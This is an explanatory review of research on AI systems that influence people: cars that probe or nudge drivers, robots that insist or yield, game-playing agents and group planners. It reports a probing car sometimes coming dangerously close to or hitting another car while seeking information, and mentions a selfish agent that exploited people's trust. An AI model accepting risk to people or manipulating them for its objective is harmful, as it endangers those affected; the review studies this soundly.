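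Suppose a driver cares equally about traveling at 30 meters per second and matching the speed $w$ of the car in front. Her reward for traveling at speed $v$ is $-(v-30)^2 - (v-w)^2$, which is highest at $v = (30+w)/2$. If the car in front slows from 30 to 20, she slows from 30 to 25. The car in front can calculate that she slows by half a meter per second for each meter per second it slows. Sadigh and colleagues calculate the same kind of rate for every step of steering and acceleration, and use it to improve the car's plan little by little.

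The researchers estimated the driver's reward function with *inverse reinforcement learning*, a method for finding the rewards that make a person's recorded choices most likely. They recorded one person driving in a simulator among cars on preset routes, then fitted weights for speed, heading, position in the lane, and distance from the edge of the road and from other cars.

In three tests, the car received a bonus for having a particular effect on a human driver in another car. When the bonus was for slowing her down, the car merged in front of her. When it was for moving her sideways, the car blocked two lanes so that she took the third. At an intersection, the car backed up slightly so that she would go first. Nobody had programmed these maneuvers. The car also merged in front of her when it was just trying to reach its destination sooner.

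Ten licensed drivers then met the car in a simulator with a top-down view, a steering wheel and pedals. They drove more slowly when the car had the bonus for slowing them ($F(1,160) = 228.54$, $p < 0.0001$) and moved to whichever side it had a bonus for ($F(2,227) = 55.58$, $p < 0.0001$). They also went first at the intersection more often ($\chi^2 = 106.41$, $p < 0.0001$). They reacted in the planned direction, but not exactly as the simulated driver did.

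The driver in this model is a fixed partner, because her past encounters with the car don't affect how she reacts. The model therefore does not cover the driver in Xie and colleagues' example, who goes around a car because it braked for no reason last time.

### Testing a driver before merging

Some drivers will not brake, and others are looking at their phones. In a later version, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, let the car keep a probability $b(\theta)$ for each type of driver $\theta$, and paid it for becoming more certain:

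$$r = \lambda\left[\mathcal{H}(b_t) - \mathcal{H}(b_{t+1})\right] + r_R$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty, $r_R$ is the car's ordinary reward, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between reducing entropy and earning that reward. If the car assigns equal probabilities to a driver being attentive or distracted, the entropy is 0.69. If her reaction raises one probability to 90%, the entropy falls to 0.33 and the car receives an extra reward of $0.36\lambda$. The car therefore favors movements to which attentive and distracted drivers would react differently, such as edging into the driver's lane.

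Eight people drove alongside this car, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The car probed by edging towards the driver's lane, and went back to its own if the driver was distracted. Overall, it estimated the probability that the driver was attentive at 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones, and it was significantly more accurate when it probed than when it only observed.

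A car that watches without probing can misjudge its own effect on traffic, because a driver stuck behind a slow car travels at that car's speed, whatever speed she would prefer. In the simulations of *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a car that only watched inferred that the driver behind wanted to go no faster than the car was going. A car that probed for her preferred speed could find out that she was in a hurry, then slow down beside a wide gap in the next lane so that she changed lanes.

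### Which way to turn the table

A robot and a person are carrying a table out of a room, and have to turn it so one of them faces the door. The team is more likely to succeed if the robot faces the door, because its sensor has a clear view of the exit. The person doesn't know this and may try to turn the table the other way. If the two push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, turn the idea of a person with a short memory, described earlier, into a formula called the *bounded-memory adaptation model*. If the person is following plan $\mu_H$ and the robot's last few moves fit plan $\mu_R$, the person's next plan is

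$$\mu_H' = \begin{cases} \mu_R & \text{with probability } \alpha \\ \mu_H & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha \end{cases}$$

The number $\alpha$ is the person's *adaptability*. Someone with $\alpha = 0$ never gives way, and someone with $\alpha = 1$ always follows the robot. The model also allows a small chance of a random action, so one odd move doesn't mislead the robot. Unlike Sadigh and colleagues' driver, this person is an adaptive partner.

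The robot can't see $\alpha$, so it infers it from how the person responds to disagreement. If it starts by treating 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely, it estimates a 50% chance that the person will switch. After each refusal, it multiplies the probability of each value by $1-\alpha$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. After one refusal, the five probabilities are 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and zero, and the estimated chance that the person will switch next time falls to 25%. After a second refusal, it is about 17%. The robot learns nothing about $\alpha$ from steps on which the two agree.

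Whether the robot should insist depends on how much it could gain. If the robot's way is worth 4 points more than the person's and each step of disagreement loses 1 point, another attempt with a chance $p$ of success is worthwhile when $4p > 1-p$, or $p > 0.2$. The robot would try twice and give way after the second refusal. Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot makes this choice by solving a POMDP in which only the person's adaptability is hidden, so the same policy works for everyone. In a sample run, the robot gave way after two steps to a simulated person with $\alpha = 0$, while one with $\alpha = 1$ followed the robot after a single step.

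### Performance and trust

To test the robot, Nikolaidis and colleagues had 69 people do the table task online. Each person clicked a button to choose a direction, and a video showed the table turning if the robot had chosen the same one. The researchers wanted more people to prefer the worse direction, so they told them that the table already leaned slightly that way.

The study compared the adaptive robot with two others. A *fixed* robot always turned the table its own way, so the person had to give in to finish the task. A *cross-trained* robot had swapped roles with the person beforehand to learn what they preferred. People were more likely to adopt the better direction with the adaptive robot than with the cross-trained one ($p = 0.036$), and rated it no worse as a teammate. They also found it more trustworthy than the fixed robot ($p = 0.048$). Both p-values are close to the usual threshold,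 and participants only clicked through videos, which takes none of the effort of disagreeing with a robot while moving a real table.

In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), Nikolaidis and colleagues found a similar pattern with the robot arm and two bottles described earlier. Teams performed worst when the arm always followed the user, because users guided it to the worse bottle. They performed best when the arm ignored the user, but people trusted that arm least. An adaptive arm fell between the two on both measures, though people did not trust it significantly less than the arm that always followed them. Designers can make the adaptive arm behave more like either of the others by changing its settings.

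However, the stubborn arm performs perfectly because Nikolaidis and colleagues define good performance as reaching the goal that the robot rates best, which a robot that ignores people always does. The experiments measure how much is lost when the robot gives way to a mistaken person, but not when it insists on a mistaken choice of its own.

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) report two further experiments on whether adaptability lasts in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*. In the first, they expected stubborn people to trust the adaptive robot more as they repeated the task, and then to become more willing to follow it, but results from 43 people did not support this. In the second, with 58 people, those who had refused to adapt in the table task were also less likely to adapt when they met a robot in a corridor and had to choose a side to pass on. A robot might therefore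 carry over what it has learned about a person to a new task, at least as a first guess.

The bounded-memory model doesn't explain why a person switches. In another model by Nikolaidis and colleagues, the person, like Sadigh and colleagues' driver, chooses a best response, in this case to the robot's last action. The person may misunderstand what the robot can do, but can learn from what happens next. The robot can therefore gain by failing on purpose. In a table-clearing task, the robot could not lift a full water bottle at the far end of its reach. It tried anyway at the start so that the person would see it fail and plan around that.

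### Getting people to show what they want

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the person knows the right goal and the robot doesn't. A person and a robot take turns preparing one of 30 meals, and only the person knows which. Many recipes start the same way, so a robot that only watches may learn which meal it is too late to help much.

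The robot looks for *critical decision points*, where people with different goals would do different things next. It scores each state $s$ by adding up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

$$M(s) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\bar{\pi}_i(\cdot \mid s),\, \bar{\pi}_j(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

$\bar{\pi}_i$ gives the probabilities of the person's next actions if the goal is $i$, and $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If every recipe calls for a spoon next, $M$ is zero. The robot plans up to four moves ahead, and favors actions that suit many recipes and leave the person to take the ones that reveal the meal. Suppose it has narrowed the meal down to oatmeal or a parfait. It fetches a spoon, which is useful for either, and the person then has to fetch salt or sugar, which reveals the meal because only the parfait needs sugar.

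In simulation, the pair took an average of 0.70 more steps than the recipe required, on recipes averaging 18.7 steps. An information-seeking method from research on autonomous driving took 7.02 extra steps, and a method that inferred the goal without steering towards decision points took 11.0. According to Ghose and colleagues, a robot using the driving method could become more certain of the wrong meal and fetch ingredients the person didn't need. Their own robot's probes added few steps because they were mostly jobs that somebody had to do anyway.

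The simulated people were fixed partners who followed recipes and never changed their minds. The team also tested the method on a real robot by making two meals, with one of the researchers as the cook. The method needed one extra step for one meal and three for the other, while the other methods needed seven to ten. The researchers also used the idea in a game of hide-and-seek, where a robot caught the hider sooner by steering towards places where different hiding strategies would diverge. A hider who noticed this could start avoiding those places, but the method assumes that people keep the same strategy.

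### Who goes first at a crossing

Pedestrians and drivers usually settle who goes first without any such planning. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, used a computer game to study how. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and their paths cross. Both start with 50 points and lose some whenever they change speed. The first to cross gains 50. If they collide, both lose all their points and receive a further penalty, which is 100 for the vehicle's player and 150 for the pedestrian's.

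From 3,456 games between 96 people, the researchers found three features that separated smooth crossings from bad ones:

- *Outcome predictability* means that both players can tell early who will go first. Yang and colleagues measured it by the entropy of a neural network's predictions during the game.
- *Value alignment* means that one player claims priority and the other yields. The measure is an angle for each player, from 0° for pure self-interest to 90° for pure altruism. In good crossings, the two angles add up to about 90°. A lower total means that both are racing, and a higher one that both are holding back.
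- *Advantage awareness* means that the player who is closer or faster usually goes first. When neither had an advantage in position or speed, the vehicle still tended to go first.

The scoring helps to explain that last tendency. Apart from the penalty for changing speed, a pedestrian who walks on gets 100 points if the vehicle yields and −150 if it doesn't, while one who waits gets 50. Walking on therefore gives a higher expected score only if the chance that the vehicle yields is above 80%. For the vehicle, which would lose fewer points, the threshold is 75%.

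Yang and colleagues then gave the three principles to five language models and tested them at 6,924 moments from the recorded games. With only a description of the task, three of the models had a higher estimated collision risk than people and did not get across first any more often. Telling the models to put safety first reduced collisions but made them too cautious. With the three principles, the same three models had a lower collision risk than people and went first about as often.

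The other player in these tests was a recording, so it could not react to the model. For live games, the researchers trained small, fast policies from the language models. When playing with people, the policy that followed the principles scored nearly four times as much as the baseline and 43% more than pairs of people had. This is much stronger evidence than the tests with recordings, though it doesn't show what would happen if people came to know the AI. When Yang and colleagues collected the human games, they mixed up the pairs and hid each partner's identity to limit learning.

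### When people learn how the car behaves

The car in Sadigh and colleagues' study plans as if the driver will work out her best response to it. The researchers acknowledge that people rarely do this in everyday life, and say their model would fail with an adversarial driver. They argue that the model only has to be good enough for the next few moments, after which the car observes the driver again. The simulator results support this for brief, ordinary encounters.

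Over many encounters, people can learn to take advantage of a car or robot that gives way. If everyone knows that a car always yields, the chance that it will yield is 100%, above the 80% the pedestrian needs, so she should walk on every time. A car that merges by making others brake has a similar weakness. It replans constantly and avoids collisions, so a driver who refuses to brake can make it back down. The table-carrying robot would also give way to anyone who had learned to refuse twice, and would wrongly record that person as unable to adapt. This matters more on a road, where each driver wants to go first, than with the table, where the person and the robot both want to get through the door.

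One answer is to make yielding depend on what the other driver does. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a car that does this at intersections, using a model built from human drivers' behavior. In a virtual-reality simulator, people had significantly more positive experiences with it than with cars that always or never yielded. The comparison doesn't show whether people would exploit this car less. Testing that would require people to meet the car repeatedly and have a reason to exploit it.

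Field evidence mostly covers how people react when they first encounter a driverless car. In one outdoor experiment with 67 people, researchers hid a driver inside a car-seat costume, so the car appeared to drive itself past a crosswalk and round a traffic circle. Pedestrians said they saw no driver, yet crossed smoothly unless the car moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to step out. This suggests that people at first treat a driverless car much like any other. The experiment can't show whether they become bolder once they learn that such cars stop. TRL, a British transport research organization, described drivers' responses to automated vehicles as "relatively under-researched" and studied them in a simulator, where people may take more risks because nobody can get hurt.

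A car that is hard to exploit may also be unpleasant for other drivers. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that cars that plan as if driving were a game between players "are starting to become more aggressive", and that this affects people who are not perfectly rational. It proposes that cars also optimize for courtesy to other drivers, and finds that courtesy helps explain recorded human driving. A courteous car would give up a small gain that would greatly inconvenience another driver. But if it always gave way, people could exploit it.

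Influence can also be dangerous. In their experiments on probing, Sadigh and colleagues found that the car's ordinary reward for safety and progress was not enough to stop it from sometimes coming dangerously close to the other car or even hitting it. Distracted drivers are the ones the car most needs to identify, but they are also the least likely to react in time when it edges over.

*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview of this research, presents influence as a way to reach safer outcomes. For example, a car that detects a distracted driver can leave her more room. But if the reward only discourages collisions, the planner can still accept some risk to gain information or speed. *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a doctoral thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, instead makes safety the central problem and looks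 for ways to control a robot that account for its influence on people.

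## Repeated prisoner's dilemmas between people and machines

A car that always yields invites people to take advantage of it. The standard game for studying this problem is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a mixed-motive game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, used these payoffs, with the person's points first:

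| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Person cooperates** | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| **Person defects** | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

Both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. But in a single round, each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. A person who defects gets 37 points instead of 30 if the AI cooperates, and 17 instead of 0 if the AI defects.

### How repetition makes cooperation pay

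In the experiment, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another with the same partner, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Suppose the AI plays *grim trigger*, which means that it cooperates until the person defects and then defects for the rest of the game. A person who always cooperates can expect $5 \times 30 = 150$ points. One who always defects gets 37 in the first round and 17 in each later one, for an expected total of 105. More generally, if $\delta$ is the chance of another round, cooperating is at least as good when

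$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \ge T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P} = \frac{37-30}{37-17} = 0.35$$

where $R$ is the payoff when both cooperate, $P$ the payoff when both defect, and $T$ the payoff for defecting against a partner who cooperates.

Whether cooperation earns the person more also depends on the AI's policy. The table shows the person's expected total payoff against four policies, including *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move.

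| AI's policy | Person always cooperates | Person always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 150 | 185 |
| Always defect | 0 | 85 |
| Grim trigger | 150 | 105 |
| Tit-for-tat | 150 | 105 |

Only the two policies that retaliate make cooperation the better choice. Tit-for-tat also lets the person restore cooperation after defecting. If she defects once and then cooperates, she loses one round to retaliation and can expect 133 points in total. In a pair, retaliation affects only the player who defected, unlike in a larger group.

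The person doesn't know the AI's policy at the start, though. Suppose she thinks it either plays grim trigger or always defects. Opening with cooperation gains her 45 points in the first case and loses her 17 in the second, so it is worthwhile if she estimates the chance of grim trigger at more than $17/62$, or about 27%. A message from the AI can help by raising her estimate.

### An algorithm that proposes deals

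In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) looked for an algorithm that could learn to cooperate with an unfamiliar partner within a few rounds. They compared 25 existing algorithms across a wide range of two-player games. Versions of tit-for-tat did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not consistently in other games. Only S++ performed near the top on every measure.

S++ starts by calculating a set of strategies, called *experts*, from the game's payoffs. Some experts always play their part in a particular compromise, such as both players cooperating or the two taking turns to get the higher payoff. Others offer the same compromises but punish a partner who breaks them, until the partner has gained nothing by breaking them. Another expert is a simple RL program.

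To choose among them, S++ keeps an *aspiration level* $\alpha$, the average payoff per round that it considers achievable, and uses only experts that could reach it. After following an expert for $m$ rounds with an average payoff of $\bar{r}$, it updates the level:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \lambda^m \alpha + (1-\lambda^m)\,\bar{r}$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\lambda^m$ is 0.9, an aspiration of 3 falls to 2.8 after a stretch that paid only 1 per round. S++ keeps its strategy while its payoffs meet the aspiration and tries others when they don't.

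S++ worked well with copies of itself but not with people. In four games of at least 50 rounds, people and S++ both cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people also failed to cooperate consistently.

Crandall and colleagues then added messages and called the new version S#. Before each round, both players could send messages from a fixed list. S# chose messages that matched its current expert's behavior, such as proposing a plan, threatening to punish a partner who broke it, or announcing forgiveness. If its partner proposed a plan that met its aspiration, S# favored experts that fit the plan. It gave less weight to messages from partners who did not follow their own proposals.

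The tests of S# involved 220 people and 472 repeated games. In the last study, 66 people played a prisoner's dilemma, a turn-taking game called the Alternator Game, and Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way. They played with S# and with each other, and the software hid who the partner was. Without messages, neither pairs of people nor people paired with S# cooperated often. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation for both kinds of pair. Two copies of S# playing without messages cooperated about as often as the other pairs did with messages. The copies cooperated far more consistently when they could send messages too.

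Pairs of S# did better than pairs of people partly because S# rarely stopped cooperating once cooperation was established and usually did what it had proposed. Many people defected after several rounds of mutual cooperation, which almost always lowered their own earnings, and a sizable share broke promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had been as loyal and honest.

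These results favor a policy that proposes a fair deal, keeps to it and punishes a partner who doesn't. But since participants didn't know when they were playing with a machine, the study can't show how they would have treated a partner they knew was one.

### When people know that the partner is a machine

*Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) separated the effect of playing with a machine from the effect of believing that the partner is a machine. In the experiment, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma without exchanging messages, about half with S++ and half with another person. The researchers correctly told about half of each group whether their partner was a person or a machine, and told the rest the opposite.

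People cooperated slightly more with S++ (46% of the time) than with other people (41%), mainly because cooperation between people declined over the game. But they cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a bot, a tendency known as the *machine penalty*. When S++ was correctly identified as a bot, cooperation fell by about 10 percentage points, which eliminated its advantage.

The penalty emerged clearly only in the second and third rounds, when people who thought their partner was a bot were less forgiving and less willing to return cooperation. The researchers told another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this made no difference.

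S++'s aspiration level fell as people defected, and fell further when they knew they were playing a machine. A lower aspiration level makes S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation, so the algorithm may have helped keep cooperation low. A policy that kept offering full cooperation while still punishing defection might have done better, but the experiment did not test one.

People might cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to defect, or because they are more willing to exploit them. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested these explanations in nine experiments with nearly 2,000 people. Participants played each game only once, so they didn't have to worry about retaliation. The AI's choices imitated those of people in the same game.

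In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. People in the second role expected an AI to trust them about as often as a person would (83% and 79%), but they were much less likely to choose 70 each after an AI trusted them than after a person did. The table gives cooperation rates from five games.

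| Game | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity (final choice) | 43% | 22% |

The difference in the Stag Hunt was not significant. In that game, a player who expects the partner to cooperate earns most by cooperating too, so exploiting the partner gains nothing. In the Reciprocity game, where the partner has already taken a risk to be kind, people felt significantly less guilty about exploiting an AI than about exploiting a person.

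People's guilt therefore won't reliably protect an AI that always cooperates. Karpus and colleagues warn that people may exploit AI more readily if companies and lawmakers announce that it will be benevolent by default. In a repeated game, the AI can at least respond to exploitation in later rounds.

### One conversation with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos combined free conversation with disclosure that the partner was an AI. Of their 234 participants, 180 played with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, knowing it was an AI, and 54 played with another person. Everyone played seven repeated games, each with a new human partner or a new copy of the AI with no memory of earlier games.

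| Partner and chat | People | Rounds in which the participant cooperated | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 49% | 45% |
| AI, chat before the first round | 72 | 84% | 81% |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 85% | 83% |
| Person, chat before every round | 54 | 76% | 69% |

One conversation before play raised people's cooperation from 49% to 84%, but chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. In an earlier experiment with pairs of people and the same basic payoffs, the extra conversations had added 11 points. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people use the extra conversations to repair cooperation after a defection, which they seldom needed to do with the AI. In every condition, GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least about nine in ten games, and it rarely defected first. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64%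 of games, and the person was almost always the first to defect.

Tit-for-tat was the best single description of the AI's play in every condition. Cooperating with it would therefore have been worthwhile even without chat, but people had to discover that for themselves, and some seem to have done so. In the condition without chat, both players cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three, although the later games were also shorter. People who could talk to the AI cooperated at a high rate from the start.

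The AI wrote most of the messages about rules. When chat came only before the first round, 21% of people's contributions stated a rule for the game, such as "I'll copy your last move", compared with only 3% when they could chat every round. This affects one of the paper's main findings, that participants almost always kept promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. The figures combine people's messages with the AI's. With chat before every round, people made only about 14 threats, but the analysis covers 108 cases in which a player had threatened to punish and the partner then defected. GPT-5.2 must have made most of those threats. It apparently left about half of these defections unpunished, yet cooperation stayed high.

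### Whether chat removed the machine penalty

With chat before every round, people cooperated 8 points more with the AI than with another person. The difference was just short of significance ($p = 0.051$) and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. There was therefore no sign of a machine penalty when people could talk. But no pairs of people played without chat, so the experiment can't show whether chat removed a penalty or there was never one with this AI.

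The two AI conditions with chat also took place at a different university from the other two, and people had 120 seconds per chat with the AI but only 40 with each other. These differences are unlikely to explain a 35-point gain from talking, but they could contribute to an 8-point gap.

People also seemed to use different strategies with the AI than with other people. Anwar and Georgalos estimated which strategies best fit people's choices when players could chat every round. With the AI, always cooperating accounted for 40% of play and tit-for-tat for none. With a person, always cooperating accounted for 15% and tit-for-tat for 40%. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people reciprocate with other people but cooperate unconditionally with the AI.

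The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker. The difference in tit-for-tat was clear ($p = 0.001$), but the difference in unconditional cooperation was not significant ($p = 0.062$). Strategies that respond to defection, such as grim trigger, still accounted for more than half of play with the AI. All these cooperative strategies produce the same moves until somebody defects, and only 16% of the rounds with the AI came after a defection, so many people may have had no reason to retaliate.

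In this experiment, cooperation was high with an AI that discussed a rule, opened cooperatively and usually defected only in retaliation. An AI that sometimes defected first would better test whether people cooperate unconditionally after a friendly chat. If they do, a selfish AI could exploit them, much as Dezfouli and colleagues' selfish agent repaid people generously and then stopped.

### Paying to punish an unfair algorithm

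People who feel little guilt about exploiting a machine may still object when it exploits them. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments in which more than 6,000 participants could give up some of their own money to punish a partner. They became as angry with unfair machines as with unfair people, and retaliated just as often.

The experiments appear to come from Eng and Yam's *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*. In their first main study, people got less satisfaction from punishing a machine than from punishing a person, but later studies only partly replicated this. According to Dolan, people felt more strongly that justice had been done if the machine sounded hurt or promised to make fairer offers.

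An AI that takes too much may therefore lose some of its gains, because people may retaliate even when doing so leaves them worse off. But retaliation improves the AI's later behavior only if its policy responds to it. S++ would search for another strategy if its payoffs fell, while an AI with a fixed policy would keep following it. A promise of fairer offers could also satisfy people even if the AI treats them no differently.

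### Why the studies disagree about a machine penalty

Differences in disclosure explain some of the disagreement. S# cooperated with people as well as other people did, but its partners didn't know it was a machine. That result is compatible with the penalty Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found when they told people that S++ was a bot.

Communication probably explains more. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* notes that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it can't talk to them, and neither of the studies that found a clear penalty allowed messages. But talking is not always enough. Karpus and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a robot talked to people without hiding that it was a machine. The human-robot pairs cooperated more efficiently than pairs of people did, but people cooperated less with the robot than with each other. GPT-5.2 could discuss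 a plan in ordinary language, and people in 2026 may also have been more used to talking with machines.

The stakes differed as well. A second player in the Trust game could gain 60 cents by exploiting the AI and had nothing to lose afterwards. If the game was chosen for payment, a person who defected against a cooperative GPT-5.2 would gain 56 pence in that round, but would lose £1.04 in each later round of mutual defection compared with mutual cooperation. People facing similar temptations can therefore behave very differently when their partner can retaliate.

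It may also matter who receives the machine's earnings. If nobody does, taking points from it harms no one, and people may reasonably feel less guilty. *Social preferences toward humans and machines* reviewed the instructions from more than 160 studies and found large differences in how researchers handled the machine's payoffs and what they told participants about them. Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented, and these participants still exploited it in the Trust game. The researchers acknowledge that people might act differently if a particular person stood to lose, as when an AI agent negotiates for its owner. None of these experiments varied communication, disclosure and the recipient of the AI's earnings together, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the penalty.

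## AI agents that raise or lower cooperation in groups of people

In a group, unlike in a pair, someone who stops contributing because of one free rider also hurts everyone who cooperated. Those cooperators may then stop contributing too, so one player's behavior can affect people who never dealt with that player. An AI agent can set this off as a member of the group. It can also influence everyone at once by deciding who interacts with whom or how the group's money is divided.

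### Slightly random bots in a coloring task

Even simple bots can change how a group behaves. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) put 20 players in a network and asked each to choose green, orange or purple. The group succeeded when no two neighbors had the same color. Players saw only their neighbors' colors and could change their own at any time for up to five minutes. They all earned more if the group finished sooner, so their interests didn't conflict.

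Groups still got stuck. Suppose Dan and Eva are neighbors and both are green. Each also has an orange neighbor and a purple one, so neither can switch without causing a new clash. Dan's orange neighbor could solve the problem by turning purple, but she has no clash of her own, so she has no reason to change. If she happens to turn purple at random, Dan can turn orange.

In some sessions, the researchers replaced three people with bots. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot chose the color least common among its neighbors, but some bots instead picked a color at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers also varied whether the bots were in the network positions with the most neighbors, those with the fewest, or random ones. In total, 4,000 people took part in 230 sessions.

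People on their own solved 20 of 30 networks, with a median time of 232.4 seconds. Groups with three central bots that made 10% of their choices at random solved 17 of 20, with a median of 103.1 seconds. None of the other eight combinations of randomness and position differed significantly from people alone, so the one significant result ($p = 0.015$) could partly reflect luck. The supplement, *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments SI*, reports a median of 70.6 seconds for groups whose bots were at the edge of the network and made 30% of their choices at random, but these groups solved only 14 of 20 networks.

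The bots also changed how people played with each other. Central bots with no randomness made people less willing to try a color that caused a clash, so groups stayed stuck for longer. Bots that were 30% random made people erratic throughout the network. With 10% randomness, people experimented more near the center and less at the edge. Clashes that neither player could fix then took up less time, even between people who had no bot neighbor. But people were less satisfied with their neighbors when the bots were more random.

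Participants in the main experiment did not know that bots were playing. When the researchers labeled the bots in a follow-up with 340 people, groups took 153.4 seconds, compared with 103.1 when the bots were unlabeled. The difference was not significant, but 20 sessions are too few to rule out a real slowdown. One participant adapted to the bots' fixed rule and reported changing color continually so that the bots could find a color that suited the bots' other neighbors.

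### A planner that recommends who should interact

Cooperation is harder in a group when each member gains by letting the others contribute. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, had bots with hand-written rules intervene in people's choice of partners in such a game, and cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, used RL to find a policy instead of writing the rules by hand.

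In their game, 16 people in a network play 15 rounds for real money. In each round, a player either cooperates with all her neighbors or defects. Cooperating costs her 0.05 per neighbor and gives each neighbor 0.10. An AI planner sees the whole network and everyone's last choice, then recommends links to make or break, which players can accept or reject.

An RL agent needs far more practice than real groups could give it, so the researchers used simulated people:

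1. They recorded people playing with no planner or with simple hand-written ones.
2. They fitted simulated players to the recordings.
3. They trained the planner with the simulated players for up to 50 million rounds.
4. They tested it on new groups of people.

After the first round, each simulated player cooperates with probability

$$P_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 x_s+\beta_2 x_n+\beta_3 x_r+\theta_i)}}$$

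where $x_s$ is the number of neighbors, $x_n$ is the number who cooperate, $x_r$ is the share who cooperate, and $\theta_i$ is the player's own tendency to cooperate. The researchers estimated the $\beta$ weights from the recordings. The formula never changes, so these players are fixed partners, but the planner can still influence them by changing who their neighbors are.

Real groups began with an average cooperation rate of 69.5%. By the last round, the rates had diverged:

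| Planner | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None, so links never changed | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 57.0% |
| Rule that clusters cooperators together | 11 | 61.2% |
| Trained with RL | 13 | 77.7% |

The trained planner was gentler on defectors than the clustering rule, which follows the common idea that groups should cut them off. The planner almost always recommended links between two cooperators and broke links between two defectors. Early in the game, it also recommended many links between defectors and cooperators, and later it broke more of these. This produced a well-connected core almost entirely of cooperators, with most of the defectors around the edge. Each defector had only a few neighbors, nearly all cooperators.

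Defectors still earned more than cooperators on average, so money alone can't explain why people cooperated. McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness and conformity also influenced them.

The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitated this strategy. It recommended breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector 4.8% of the time in the first round and 72.2% in the last. When tested with 14 new groups, the rule worked about as well as the neural network. A planner that created a similar number of links without regard to people's choices did not stop cooperation from falling, so the number of links does not explain the result.

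### A rule for sharing money that people vote for

Somebody has to decide what counts as a good outcome when a planner controls money. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) let the players decide by training an agent to win their votes.

Four people play ten rounds. One receives 10 coins per round, and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins. Everyone decides how much to put into a shared fund, which grows by 60% before a rule divides it. Suppose the richer player contributes 5 of her 10 coins and the others contribute both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, which three standard rules would divide as follows:

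| Rule | Basis for each payout | Richer player | Each other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Share of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Equal shares encourage free riding, because players get back only 0.4 of each coin they contribute. The liberal egalitarian rule rewards the poorer players' effort, but the richer player gets back half of what she put in. In the experiments, poorer players learned to contribute more under this rule, while the richer player's contributions stayed about the same.

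The researchers fitted neural networks to recorded players, as in behaviour cloning. In pilot tests, they found that people's votes depended mostly on their payouts relative to what they had received at the start of each round. A simulated player therefore votes for rule A over rule B with probability

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4(\rho_A-\rho_B)}}$$

where $\rho$ is the payout divided by the player's starting coins, added up over the rounds. If A pays half a starting allotment more in total, the player votes for it about 67% of the time.

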